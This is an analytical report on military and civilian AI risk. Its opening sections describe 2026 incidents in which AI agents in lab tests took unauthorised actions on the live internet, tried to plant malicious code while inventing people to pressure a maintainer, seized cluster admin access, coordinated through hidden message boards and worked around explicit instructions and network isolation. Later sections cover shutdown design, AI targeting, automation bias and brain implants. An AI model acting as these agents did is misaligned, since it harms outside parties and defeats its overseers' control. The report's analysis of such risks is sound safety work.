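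Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) help to separate bad behaviour from accidental internet access, because AISI allowed the access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models on simulated computer networks. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

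In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, and it stopped every run within an hour of its first alert.

AISI accepts part of the blame. It had not told the agents to leave the public alone, and errors made some tasks look impossible to solve within the rules. But some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI does not know how common this behaviour would be elsewhere, or when the agents understood that their targets were real.

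Anthropic has also withdrawn part of its original defence. In September it attributed the incidents to two kinds of misalignment: reasoning biased towards conclusions that let the model carry on, and recklessness in pursuing the task. It still found no sign that the models had goals of their own or had tried to evade oversight. By then it had found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, had pressed the company in a letter on whether the first three were the only ones. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Outsiders still depend mainly on the companies for such counts, although Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

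The reply is right about the origin of the behaviour, since every one of these attacks began with an assigned task, but it is less persuasive as reassurance. A person who assigns a task also wants the agent to avoid certain ways of doing it, and an agent that ignores those limits is misaligned even if it has no purpose of its own. Anthropic (2026), describing simulations with models from six developers, distinguishes a model that obeys a harmful request from one that pursues its own motivation. The summer's incidents fall between the two, because the requests were legitimate but the agents chose harmful means. The behaviour of the OpenAI agents that gave up on their own tasks to help the group is the hardest to explain as simple obedience.

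Better test design would prevent many such incidents, but it would not help much in a real operation, because the ministry cannot guarantee that every task has a solution or every instruction is complete.

### Whether people lost control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, was published in February, before these incidents. According to the report, AI systems did not yet have the capabilities needed for a loss of control, but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. Its demanding definition of loss of control, as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), covers systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

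None of the summer's incidents meets that definition. OpenAI's comes closest, because the agents were active for 11 days before a security alert on 19 July led the company to them. By then they had gained full administrative access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who responded to a related outage in July did not grasp what this meant. They rebuilt the affected system, which wiped the board, and restarted the tests. The agents soon had a new message board. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, however, it was able to stop the runs.

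The incident does fit a looser definition of loss of control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". OpenAI was not reliably directing its agents for those 11 days. The company calls the incident a "warning shot". One of the independent investigators goes further in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, warning that it might be the last one people get.

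The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition of Bengio's review, set two conditions for loss of control: a system must have abilities that can undermine control, and it must use them that way, whether by design or through unintended behaviour. The events of 2026 added most to the evidence on the second condition, since agents used such abilities against real organisations without anyone asking them to. The agents also showed more ability than the February judgement might suggest, particularly in working together and getting around technical barriers. But the companies and AISI have not described an agent that kept running elsewhere after its operators tried to stop it. The judgement that systems could not yet escape permanently therefore still stands, though with a smaller margin than in February. The 2026 report's warning that pre-release tests often fail to predict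 real-world behaviour now has much stronger support.

### What military use could add

Several of the conditions behind these incidents would be different in a defence ministry, and some would be worse. This is an inference from civilian tests and older military technology, not a finding about military AI agents.

Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to repeat this behaviour in ordinary use, because customers do not normally tell Claude to carry out cyberattacks. A military cyber agent would receive such instructions routinely. Its training would also reward it for finding unexpected ways into defended systems, hiding its presence and deceiving the people who run them. The ministry would want the agent to use those skills only against an enemy, but the agent that ran past the coin suggests that a system may learn a skill without learning the intended limit on its use.

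Armed forces have long experience of setting limits on who may attack what. Clear limits can help. Opus 4.7 went ahead with an attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it. But clear limits are not always enough, and many of OpenAI's agents spent days trying to get around explicit instructions about which flaw to use.

Military users may also want models that refuse less often. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon argued that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. A model that never refuses a lawful order is in one sense easier to control. But some of OpenAI's agents left the message board because they judged the hacking to be wrong, and training a model to set aside its objections might also remove that restraint. OpenAI also found that adding the instructions and software that come with the public version of ChatGPT could reduce its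 agents' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A ministry could build equivalent restraints around its own list of permitted targets, as long as it did not remove them to gain speed.

Some military systems must work without outside contact. AISI could end its runs within an hour because they were on its own machines and somebody was watching the network. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert of the most severe kind was false. Neither method would work for an agent on a submarine that stays silent for weeks. Without outside contact, the agent also could not spread to computers off the submarine, so the danger would depend mostly on what it could operate on board.

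### When protection from the enemy hinders the owner

An enemy would try to shut Cordwood down by destroying its data centre, jamming its communications or sending it false orders. To survive, the system might run at several sites, restart any copy that failed and reject commands it could not verify. Each of these measures could also make it harder for the colonel to shut the system down. He would have to reach every site, the surviving copies might restart the ones he had stopped, and the system might reject a genuine order that arrived damaged. These problems could arise even if Cordwood were not misaligned, and a misaligned Cordwood would already have these defences to use against him.

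Missile designers have faced a similar conflict. Test missiles usually carry a device that lets safety officers destroy them in flight if they go off course. Deployed American nuclear missiles do not carry one, and one long-standing objection to adding it is that an enemy might learn to trigger it.

Engineers can reduce the conflict but not remove it. They can give the stop command its own protected channel, require two officers to confirm it and put the final switch in hardware that the AI cannot alter. They can also make the system halt whenever it stops receiving a regular signal from its owner, but an enemy could then shut it down by jamming the signal. A system that keeps running without the signal is harder for its owner to stop. The ministry could set a different rule for each function, so that when Cordwood lost contact it kept blocking intruders but ended any attack of its own.

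The strongest counterargument is that military systems can be isolated. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. Secret military networks are physically separate from the public internet, and a ministry can limit which accounts, files and machines each copy of Cordwood may use. These controls are much stricter than those in the AISI and Anthropic tests. They would also have prevented or slowed much of what OpenAI's agents did, although those agents got around isolation that OpenAI had tested.

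Physically separating a network from other networks can also fail. In 2008, malicious software from a flash drive spread to classified American military networks. Separation also protects outsiders better than it protects a defense ministry, because an AI agent that misbehaves inside a secret network is already close to the ministry's most sensitive systems.

Physical isolation offers the least protection in the work that Cordwood exists to do. An agent that only drafts plans can run on a system with no connection to other networks, and an officer can carry its proposals to other systems. An agent that attacks foreign networks needs a connection to them, and one that must respond to an intrusion within seconds cannot wait for an officer to relay its response.

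## How military decisions pass to AI agents step by step

An armed force can gradually lose control of its decisions as officers hand work to AI agents one piece at a time, often for good reasons. This can happen even if the force never builds AGI and no agent disobeys an order. The American war against Iran, which began in February 2026, shows how far the early steps have gone.

### One ship and three ways to divide the work

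Suppose the ministry behind Cordwood gives its navy a similar agent to find ships that smuggle weapons parts. A duty officer decides which ships to board.

In the first year, the officer picks a ship and the agent summarises its cargo manifest, port records and intercepted radio messages on a single page. She can open the originals or ask an analyst what the summary leaves out, but if the summary looks complete, she has little reason to do either.

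A year later, the agent tracks every ship in the region, ranks them by suspicion and recommends boarding the ones at the top. The officer can reject a recommendation or read the evidence attached to it, so she has a fair chance of catching a false alarm. But she will almost certainly miss a smuggler that the agent ranked low, because she never sees that ship's file.

In the third year, the agent issues boarding orders itself after a short delay, during which the officer can cancel them. She sees the same evidence as before, but if she runs out of time, the boarding now goes ahead, whereas under the old arrangement the ship sailed on.

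Suppose the agent makes 600 recommendations to board ships in a ten-hour shift. One officer working without a break would have 60 seconds for each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, she can check only 60 of them, and the ministry would need ten officers to check them all. If 1 percent of the recommendations are wrong, there are six errors, and an officer who chooses her 60 at random will catch fewer than one of them on average. While the agent can only recommend, the other 540 ships wait for an answer. Once it can act without her, those 540 boardings go ahead, including an average of 5.4 mistaken ones.

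She can do better than those odds by checking the riskiest cases first, such as any ship from a nuclear-armed country. A second officer would also help, but less than the ministry might expect if both officers read the same summary.

### Targets in the Iran war

Captain Timothy Hawkins, spokesman for US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said AI did the initial screening of incoming data so that human analysts could concentrate on higher-level analysis and verification. *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) quotes him and also reports, from unnamed sources, that the military used the Maven Smart System. Maven is a Palantir product that draws on more than 150 data sources and includes Claude among its language models.

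Unnamed sources gave the Washington Post a fuller description. According to Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), which relays the Post's report, Maven and Claude proposed hundreds of targets during preparations for the war, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. This amounts to recommending targets, which goes beyond sorting information. The two descriptions are compatible if analysts verified each proposal, and neither describes the software ordering a strike.

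American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and more than 2,000 in about a week. The total reached 13,000 after a month, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. The first day's rate averaged one target every 86 seconds, but this doesn't show how long anyone spent checking each target, because many teams worked at once and planners had chosen some targets before the war. Estimating that time would require the number of reviewers and the hours they spent.

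The worst known mistake of the campaign was a missile strike on an Iranian elementary school that killed more than 150 people. Many critics blamed AI, but former military officials and people familiar with the bombing blamed humans, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Sources briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had used outdated intelligence that did not show the school. Inquiries therefore looked at whether a person had verified the target, Air Force Times reported.

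The strike is thus poor evidence that an AI chose badly, but it shows why verification matters when software speeds up the use of old data. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Maven project, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said targeting had withered as a career over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The shortage of people skilled at checking targets therefore began before language models arrived, so AI cannot have caused most of it. But a force already short of such people has more reason to delegate the work to AI and will find it harder to take back.

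Officers could also approve 13,000 lawful targets one by one without anyone deciding whether the whole list served a purpose. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory, which the targeting systems do not assess. Nearly nine months into the war, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region.

### The Chinese ship

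In spring 2026 an American intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military prepared to board it. CNN revealed the episode on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked at the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it, and called off the operation, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize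 Chinese ship*.

This was the lightest form of delegation, because the chatbot only answered a question, while an analyst sent the report and commanders decided what to do. But everyone who read the report relied on the analyst to check the manifest, and the analyst had not done so properly. Commanders treated the report as accurate because it was formatted like any other, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. A label saying that AI had identified the cargo might have prompted an earlier check.

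One of CNN's sources said the episode was not the only such error since these tools spread through the intelligence agencies. According to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, experienced officials, including some who support military AI, said the tools had put analysts under pressure to produce reports faster, and several sources thought young analysts were especially likely to trust the tools. Different parts of the government also use different tools and safety standards and have no common method for verifying the output, as Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* notes.

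All these accounts rest on CNN's reporting, which relied on four anonymous sources (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026). CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product, and the Pentagon did not answer its questions. One source said the intelligence report "almost started a war", but that is a guess about how China would have responded. It is more certain that an unverified AI answer got through several layers of command, and that people still had the authority and time to stop the operation.

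### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) argues that human analysts must still know when to question a machine's recommendation. This is difficult because people tend to follow an automated suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it, a problem psychologists have long studied and call automation bias.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) compared software that organises information with software that recommends decisions in a simulated command post. Eighteen volunteers matched enemy targets with friendly units that could attack them. Reliable software made them faster. When usually reliable software made a mistake, their accuracy fell further if it had recommended a decision than if it had only organised the information. The researchers advised designers who cannot guarantee perfect recommendations to let users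 inspect the raw data, but an officer with 60 seconds per ship has little time to do so.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested people's judgement about whom to kill. Participants identified figures in briefly shown images as enemies or civilians, heard a robot's opinion and then decided whether to fire. They did not know that the robot's opinions were random. When the robot disagreed with them, they usually changed their minds, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent.

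Experience with AI can help people use its advice well, but a little experience may be worse than none. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly reluctant to use its advice. Those with some knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If the same is true in armed forces, a short introductory course could make officers trust AI more without making them better at spotting its errors.

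None of these experiments tested officers in a real operation, where training is better and mistakes kill people. The participants in Holbrook's study also had no way to learn that the robot was useless. The results are good evidence that having a person present does not guarantee that errors are caught, but a navy cannot use them to estimate how many errors its own officers would miss.

The navy could measure that itself. Airports test baggage screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-ray display. A headquarters could similarly add false recommendations to the officer's queue, with safeguards to stop anyone acting on them, and count how many she rejects. A falling count over several years would be a direct sign of gradual loss of control.

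### Language models in simulated crises

Reviewers matter more if the advice they receive tends towards force. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair met six times, and each model also played itself once. Every turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, which ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They could also announce one move and make another.

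At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. The models sometimes reduced their level of violence but never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but a model chose it only once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear move, and the simulation changed it to all-out war under a rule that occasionally made moves more extreme to represent accidents.

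GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of Payne's open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference. Testing the model only without a deadline would have made it look restrained. Deadlines matter for an agent that acts unless someone objects, because they may affect its choices as well as the time a human reviewer has to check them.

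The experiment has other limits. It included only twenty-one games, the countries were imaginary, and each game produced a winner, which gave the models a reason to take risks that a real government might refuse. Some scenarios presented a leader's opportunity as one that might never return. Under the game's rules, accidents could only worsen the crisis. The models also made the decisions themselves, a role that Payne writes nobody proposes to give language models. Because the results come from only some models playing under these conditions, they do not give the probability that an AI adviser would start a nuclear war.

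In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in a role closer to an adviser's. They gave the models 151 written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked for a recommended course of action. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of their answers. Almost all of these were threats, and no model recommended actual use in more than 1.9 percent of its answers. These results differ from Payne's, which suggests that the set-up matters a great deal, since a model answering a single question has no opponent to punish and no losing position to escape.

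The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the options, and all five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. An officer who sees one answer cannot tell whether the model would repeat it. She has little time to ask again in 60 seconds, and consistent advice can still be wrong. The benchmark had no correct answers to score the models against, so it measures their tendencies and not the quality of their advice.

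Comparing models with people is more useful, since an aggressive model might still be less aggressive than a general. Jensen and colleagues cite a study by Lamparth and colleagues of a war game between the United States and China, without nuclear options, in which models' responses could be more aggressive than those of national security experts. Changes to the scenario also shifted the models' choices. These results are a reason to test each model in the setting where officers will use it, but they do not show that every model would be more aggressive than its users in every crisis.

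### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on autonomous weapons, defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every attack.

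The directive calls for realistic testing and requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. Some systems are exempt, including certain supervised ones that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive a review when the military need is urgent.

The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012, and its last well-documented revision was in January 2023. That revision added the department's ethical principles for AI and a working group to support the reviews, but kept the standard of appropriate human judgment. The directive is policy, not law, so the defence secretary can rewrite it without a vote. A law passed in December 2023 requires the secretary to notify Congress within 30 days of any change.

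Most of the tasks delegated to AI in the Iran war fall outside the directive's main controls. A chatbot that reads a cargo manifest is not a weapon, and software that ranks targets is not an autonomous weapon if an officer selects the target. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, so it would not cover Cordwood even when Cordwood attacks a foreign network on its own. And it sets no minimum time for a human judgment. The laws of war fill part of the gap by requiring commanders to take feasible precautions to verify targets, but they do not specify whether 60 seconds is enough.

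### Gradual disempowerment and the case against it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the problem from one headquarters to a whole society, arguing that institutions serve people partly because they need them. A government depends on citizens for taxes and on soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI can do the work and the fighting, the government loses one of its reasons to serve its citizens.

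Competition drives the change, as in the account by Hendrycks and colleagues. People's losses of influence in different parts of society can then reinforce one another, because AI-run companies could fund politics and AI-written media could shape what voters want. This can happen without anyone planning it or any AI seeking power. Eventually, people might be unable to recover their influence because nothing important would depend on their cooperation.

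The full argument depends on AI outperforming people across most of the economy and in government, which is close to assuming AGI. It is a theory about institutions, with no estimate of how likely the outcome is. The loss of skills inside a single headquarters could happen with much less capable AI.

One reply is that commanders have strong reasons to keep their authority. They answer for failures, they want forces that behave predictably, and they don't want an agent to start a war by boarding the wrong ship. The case of the Chinese ship supports this reply, because officials questioned the report and stopped the operation. But the reply addresses the fear that commanders will knowingly give up their authority better than the fear that they will lose the ability to use it well. Commanders who keep the power to veto any operation can still approve a false report because it looks like the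 true ones.

Another reply is that automation can prevent human mistakes. In December 2024 the American cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US Navy fighter jet over the Red Sea. A data link that helps ships identify friendly aircraft had been down for about three hours that evening, and two returning jets were labelled "unknown", according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). A reliable system that compared the ship's records with the list of aircraft still in the air might have prevented the attack. But the crew also wrongly believed that the link and another identification system were working. The case therefore supports better automation but also shows the danger of trusting it without checking.

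Which side is right may depend on how the ministry uses the time it saves. If an agent removes 500 obvious false alarms, the officer has six minutes for each of the remaining 100 ships and may do better than she did alone. If the ministry then gives her a larger region with another 500 ships, she again has only 60 seconds for each. The Pentagon's policy of moving fast makes the larger workload plausible.

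### How agents compare

New models can improve an agent within months, but the agent takes over a decision only when an organisation changes its procedures. This gives a defence ministry more time to check each step than it would have in a rapid push to AGI. War can shorten that time. According to one of the Washington Post's sources, Maven and Claude cut planning from weeks to almost real time.

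A ministry can easily install the same agent in twenty headquarters, whereas an experienced targeting officer takes years to train. But every copy has the same faults, so all twenty headquarters could misread a situation in the same way on the same day.

Handing a task to AI is easiest to reverse while people still know how to do it themselves. Trump's February order against Anthropic gave agencies six months to remove its technology, and the military kept using Claude in the meantime. Anews reported that one source told the Post the Pentagon depended heavily on Claude, and that the administration could use its legal powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. This suggests that the Pentagon depends on having a model of this kind, so replacing Claude with another supplier's model would not show that it could do without AI.

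Many faults will show up in small tests, because a headquarters can easily repeat questions and plant errors. Others will appear only under a deadline or in an unfamiliar war. Rivals would find these faults harder to detect. If Chinese officials saw American troops board one of their ships, they could not easily tell whether the US government had chosen a confrontation or an analyst had trusted a chatbot's wrong answer.

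Many people can halt an ordinary agent. The duty officer can cancel a boarding, her commander can suspend the agent, and the minister can end the contract. Unlike the agents that broke out of their tests in 2026, an ordinary agent stays within its limits. But a commander who suspended it after several years of use might not have the ten trained officers needed to replace it.

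## Brain-computer interfaces and bioengineering as slower routes to greater capability

An armed force could try to make its own people more capable instead of handing decisions to AI agents. It could connect their brains to computers or change them through bioengineering. Both approaches have advanced much more slowly than AI, partly because a surgeon has to fit each implant and a genetically selected child takes about twenty years to grow up.

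### Why machines might get there first

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge described four ways technology might produce something more intelligent than a human. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent by themselves, or large networks might do so together with their users. People might also work so closely with computers that the combination counted as superhuman, and biologists might find ways to improve the brain. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

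Vinge thought that using computers to help people was probably "a much easier road" than building AI, because engineers would only have to build on a human brain that already works. He therefore did not expect AI to come first. His argument about speed concerned what would happen once a superhuman machine existed. He imagined a prisoner whose guards think a million times more slowly. Over years of its own time, the prisoner could devise "helpful advice" that led them to set it free.

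Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who co-wrote the race model, was more confident that machines would pull ahead. In his short essay *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), he pointed out that an artificial neuron can work a million times faster than a biological one. That figure compares components, so a whole AI would not necessarily think a million times faster than a person. He also argued that each copy of an artificial mind could start with everything its predecessors had learned, whereas every human has to begin again as a baby.

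In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom explains why he doubted that brain implants would close the gap. The LessWrong discussion *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* quotes the relevant chapter at length. Brain surgery can cause infection, bleeding and cognitive decline, so healthy people would need a large benefit to accept it. The eye already sends nearly 10 million bits a second to a part of the brain that is very good at interpreting them. Sending more would not make anyone think faster unless engineers also upgraded most of the rest of the brain. A device that could do all that would amount to AGI and would no longer need to be implanted.

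He was more hopeful about improving human biology, though he did not expect it to help people "keep up with the machines", as he put it in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*. Cleverer people would make faster progress in computer science, so machines would overtake them sooner. He still thought enhancement was worthwhile because he wanted more competent people to oversee the change.

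One reader in the LessWrong discussion objected that a person and a machine together should beat either alone, as teams of a competent chess player and a laptop then did. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. The reader had also expected the machine to do more and more of the combined system's thinking. Combining the two may therefore give people an advantage for some years without keeping them in charge indefinitely.

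### How an implant turns an intention into a command

Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, places a device in the skull, and a robot inserts flexible threads into the area of the brain that controls the hands. When a paralysed person tries to move a hand, electrodes on the threads detect tiny changes in voltage as nearby neurons fire. The implant sends these signals to a computer by radio. Software trained on the person's earlier attempts works out the intended movement and moves a cursor, which the user watches and corrects.

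Researchers measure the speed of a brain-computer interface in bits per second. Choosing correctly among eight equally likely targets conveys three bits, so three correct choices a second would convey nine bits per second. According to Neuralink's figures in Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), able-bodied people average 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse. Several Neuralink participants have reached that range, and one exceeded 10 within his first week. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* reports that others have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements that stand for letters.

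If these company figures are right, the implant lets a paralysed person control a computer roughly as well as other people can with a mouse. That is a remarkable medical result, but it offers very little to a healthy officer, who already has that control without surgery.

In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Maitreyee Wairagkar and colleagues at the University of California, Davis described an implant that turned one man's attempts to speak into sound within about a fortieth of a second. He had ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Listeners understood nearly 60 percent of the words, compared with 4 percent when he spoke without the device.

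In *Think Fast*, the rival company Paradromics claims a much higher rate of over 200 bits per second on a benchmark it designed itself. The company played coded tones to sheep and decoded the sounds from their brains. This is good evidence that the hardware can carry a lot of information, but not that a person could produce commands at that rate.

The number of users is still small. Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by 25 November, when it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed its first pivotal trial, according to *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (Dent, 2026). A pivotal trial is meant to provide the main evidence for approving a device for sale. This permission is not approval of the implant, and the company has not said how many people will take part or how long the trial will run,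 according to *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026).

Safety evidence is therefore limited too. Some threads pulled out of the first recipient's brain after his operation in 2024. Tesla Mag reports that the signal was better in 18 of the next 20 participants and that Neuralink says it has recorded no serious harm from the device. With so few users, a complication that affects one person in a hundred could easily not have appeared yet.

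Non-invasive devices avoid surgery but receive a much poorer signal. Electrodes on the scalp pick up the combined activity of huge numbers of neurons after the skull has blurred it, so the software looks for broad patterns, such as the difference between imagining a movement of the left hand and one of the right. In 2025 researchers at Meta tested whether AI could recover more. They recorded the brain activity of 35 healthy volunteers typing sentences and tried to reconstruct the text from it. With scalp electrodes, they got about 67 percent of the characters wrong. A scanner that measures the brain's magnetic fields reduced the error rate to 32 percent, but it needs a shielded room and was still far less accurate than the keyboards the volunteers were using.

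### What DARPA tried to build

The Pentagon wants brain-computer interfaces that do not require surgery. DARPA, its agency for high-risk research, has funded brain interfaces since the 1970s. In 2015 it revealed that Jan Scheuermann, a paralysed woman with a brain implant, had flown a simulated F-35 fighter with her thoughts. Few healthy pilots would accept an operation for that, so in 2018 DARPA announced the Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology (N3) programme.

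Through N3, DARPA sought a portable device for able-bodied troops that could both read from the brain and write to it. It wanted the device to work with 16 separate points in a piece of brain tissue no larger than a small pea, within 50 milliseconds. Some of the six teams it chose in 2019 used only equipment outside the body. Others planned to put tiny particles into the brain without surgery, for example by injection, to convert neural signals into something a helmet could detect. DARPA suggested that troops might use the device to control swarms of drones or defend computer networks.

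The published results are far from that goal. In 2022 a team led from Rice University stimulated the brains of fruit flies with a magnetic field, and the flies spread their wings about half a second after the field was switched on. But the researchers had first altered the flies' genes and injected nanoparticles into their brains. No team has publicly shown a device that meets N3's targets in a person. DARPA could have unreleased results, though the teams are at universities and companies that usually publish successful work.

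### China's state plans

China has moved faster than the United States in approving and promoting medical devices. On 13 March 2026, its medical regulator approved NEO, an implant that the Shanghai company Neuracle developed with Tsinghua University. *China approves world's first implantable brain-computer interface for medical use*, in People's Daily, reports that surgeons place the coin-sized device inside the skull but outside the dura, the membrane around the brain. The device detects when a patient tries to grasp and signals an air-powered glove to close the hand.

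Because NEO stays outside the brain, it is safer to implant but records a less detailed signal. It has fewer channels than competing implants and is approved only for people who still have some use of their upper arms, according to Mediafax's *China devansează Neuralink. Primul implant creier-computer aprobat înaintea companiei lui Elon Musk*. The trials involved about 36 patients. The approval therefore shows that China can move an implant quickly from trial to hospital, but it is weak evidence that China has the more capable technology.

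The government is building an industry around such devices. It assigned the implant a medical insurance code within a week of the approval, and its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 names brain-computer interfaces as one of six priority future industries (ECNS, *China leads the world in invasive BCI products*, 2026). Leading hospitals are to begin pilot use of a Chinese system by 2027, and officials want clinical guidelines and technical standards by 2030 (China Daily, *Homegrown BCI system set to expand*, 2026). In September the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the main state research body, made interfaces a priority in its own plan but published no budget or milestones for them (Inside BCI, *Chinese Academy of Sciences names brain-computer interfaces a priority field*, 2026).

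These are medical and industrial plans. The clearest official claim of a military purpose comes from the US Commerce Department, which restricted exports to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences in December 2021. The department said the academy and its institutes were using biotechnology for military purposes, including "purported brain-control weaponry", but it released no evidence of such a weapon. China's military could draw on the civilian work, as it does with language models, but the public record does not show how far it has done so.

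### Whether an interface would keep people in control

Al Emondi, who managed N3 for DARPA, justified the programme in 2019 by saying that drones, AI and cyber operations might make conflicts move too quickly for people to manage with existing tools. He hoped a brain interface would let commanders remain "meaningfully involved". Musk makes the broader promise that implants will eventually augment "intelligence and senses and bandwidth dramatically", according to IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability*.

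A direct link between brain and machine would save the time between deciding and acting, but that is only a small part of the delay. A person takes about a fifth to a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on. An implant might save up to a tenth of a second by detecting the intention before the finger moves. That could matter to someone defending against an incoming missile, but an automatic system would still be faster.

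A brain implant that lets people enter their answers faster would make almost no difference to a decision that requires thought. Suppose a naval officer needs ten minutes to check properly whether an AI agent has picked the right ship, and spends two seconds of that time clicking on her answer. An implant that eliminated those two seconds would let her check 60.2 ships in a ten-hour shift instead of 60. She would still have to read the cargo manifest, compare it with other evidence and make up her mind, while the agent went on producing a recommendation every minute.

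Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology think human thought itself limits how fast people can communicate with computers. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, published in *Neuron* in 2025, they reviewed tasks from typing to memorising cards and found that people act on only about 10 bits of information a second. They predict that Musk, with an implant, would communicate with a computer at about that rate, and suggest he could use a telephone instead. Their figure depends on which choices a researcher counts as information, so the true limit could be several times higher. Even if it were ten times higher, people would be far behind software that works a hundred times faster than they do and runs in thousands of copies.

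Interfaces might help more by detecting a supervisor's doubt. When people see a mistake, their brains often produce a distinctive signal before they speak or move. In 2017 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Boston University used scalp electrodes to detect this signal in people watching a robot sort objects into two bins, and the robot could then correct itself. A naval AI agent might pause a boarding when its supervisor reacted to something on the screen. But this would work only if the supervisor could see the mistake, and a supervisor who saw only a well-formatted report could not have reacted to the error in the manifest that led to the near-boarding of the Chinese ship in 2026.

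An interface could therefore make a person's veto slightly faster and easier to use, but it would not give her the understanding to use it well.

### An attack on the user

A brain interface also gives an enemy a new target. With an ordinary screen, an attacker can falsify what an officer sees or forge her orders. An interface that reads her brain could also reveal some of what she is thinking. In 2025, Erin Kunz and colleagues at Stanford University reported that implants in four people's speech areas could decode words they only imagined saying. In some tests the researchers could also detect numbers that participants were silently counting, although nobody had asked them to say the numbers to themselves. The team proposed a safeguard: the device would ignore inner speech until the user thinks of a password.

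Devices that write to the brain carry a more serious risk, because an attacker could change how the user feels or moves. Doctors already treat Parkinson's disease with electrical brain stimulation, which can affect mood and impulsiveness. In 2018 researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium found that they could intercept and forge wireless messages to a commercial brain stimulator. Nobody has publicly documented an enemy doing this to a soldier, and current devices could not insert a specific belief or order. But an attacker would not need that precision to make an operator drowsy or reckless.

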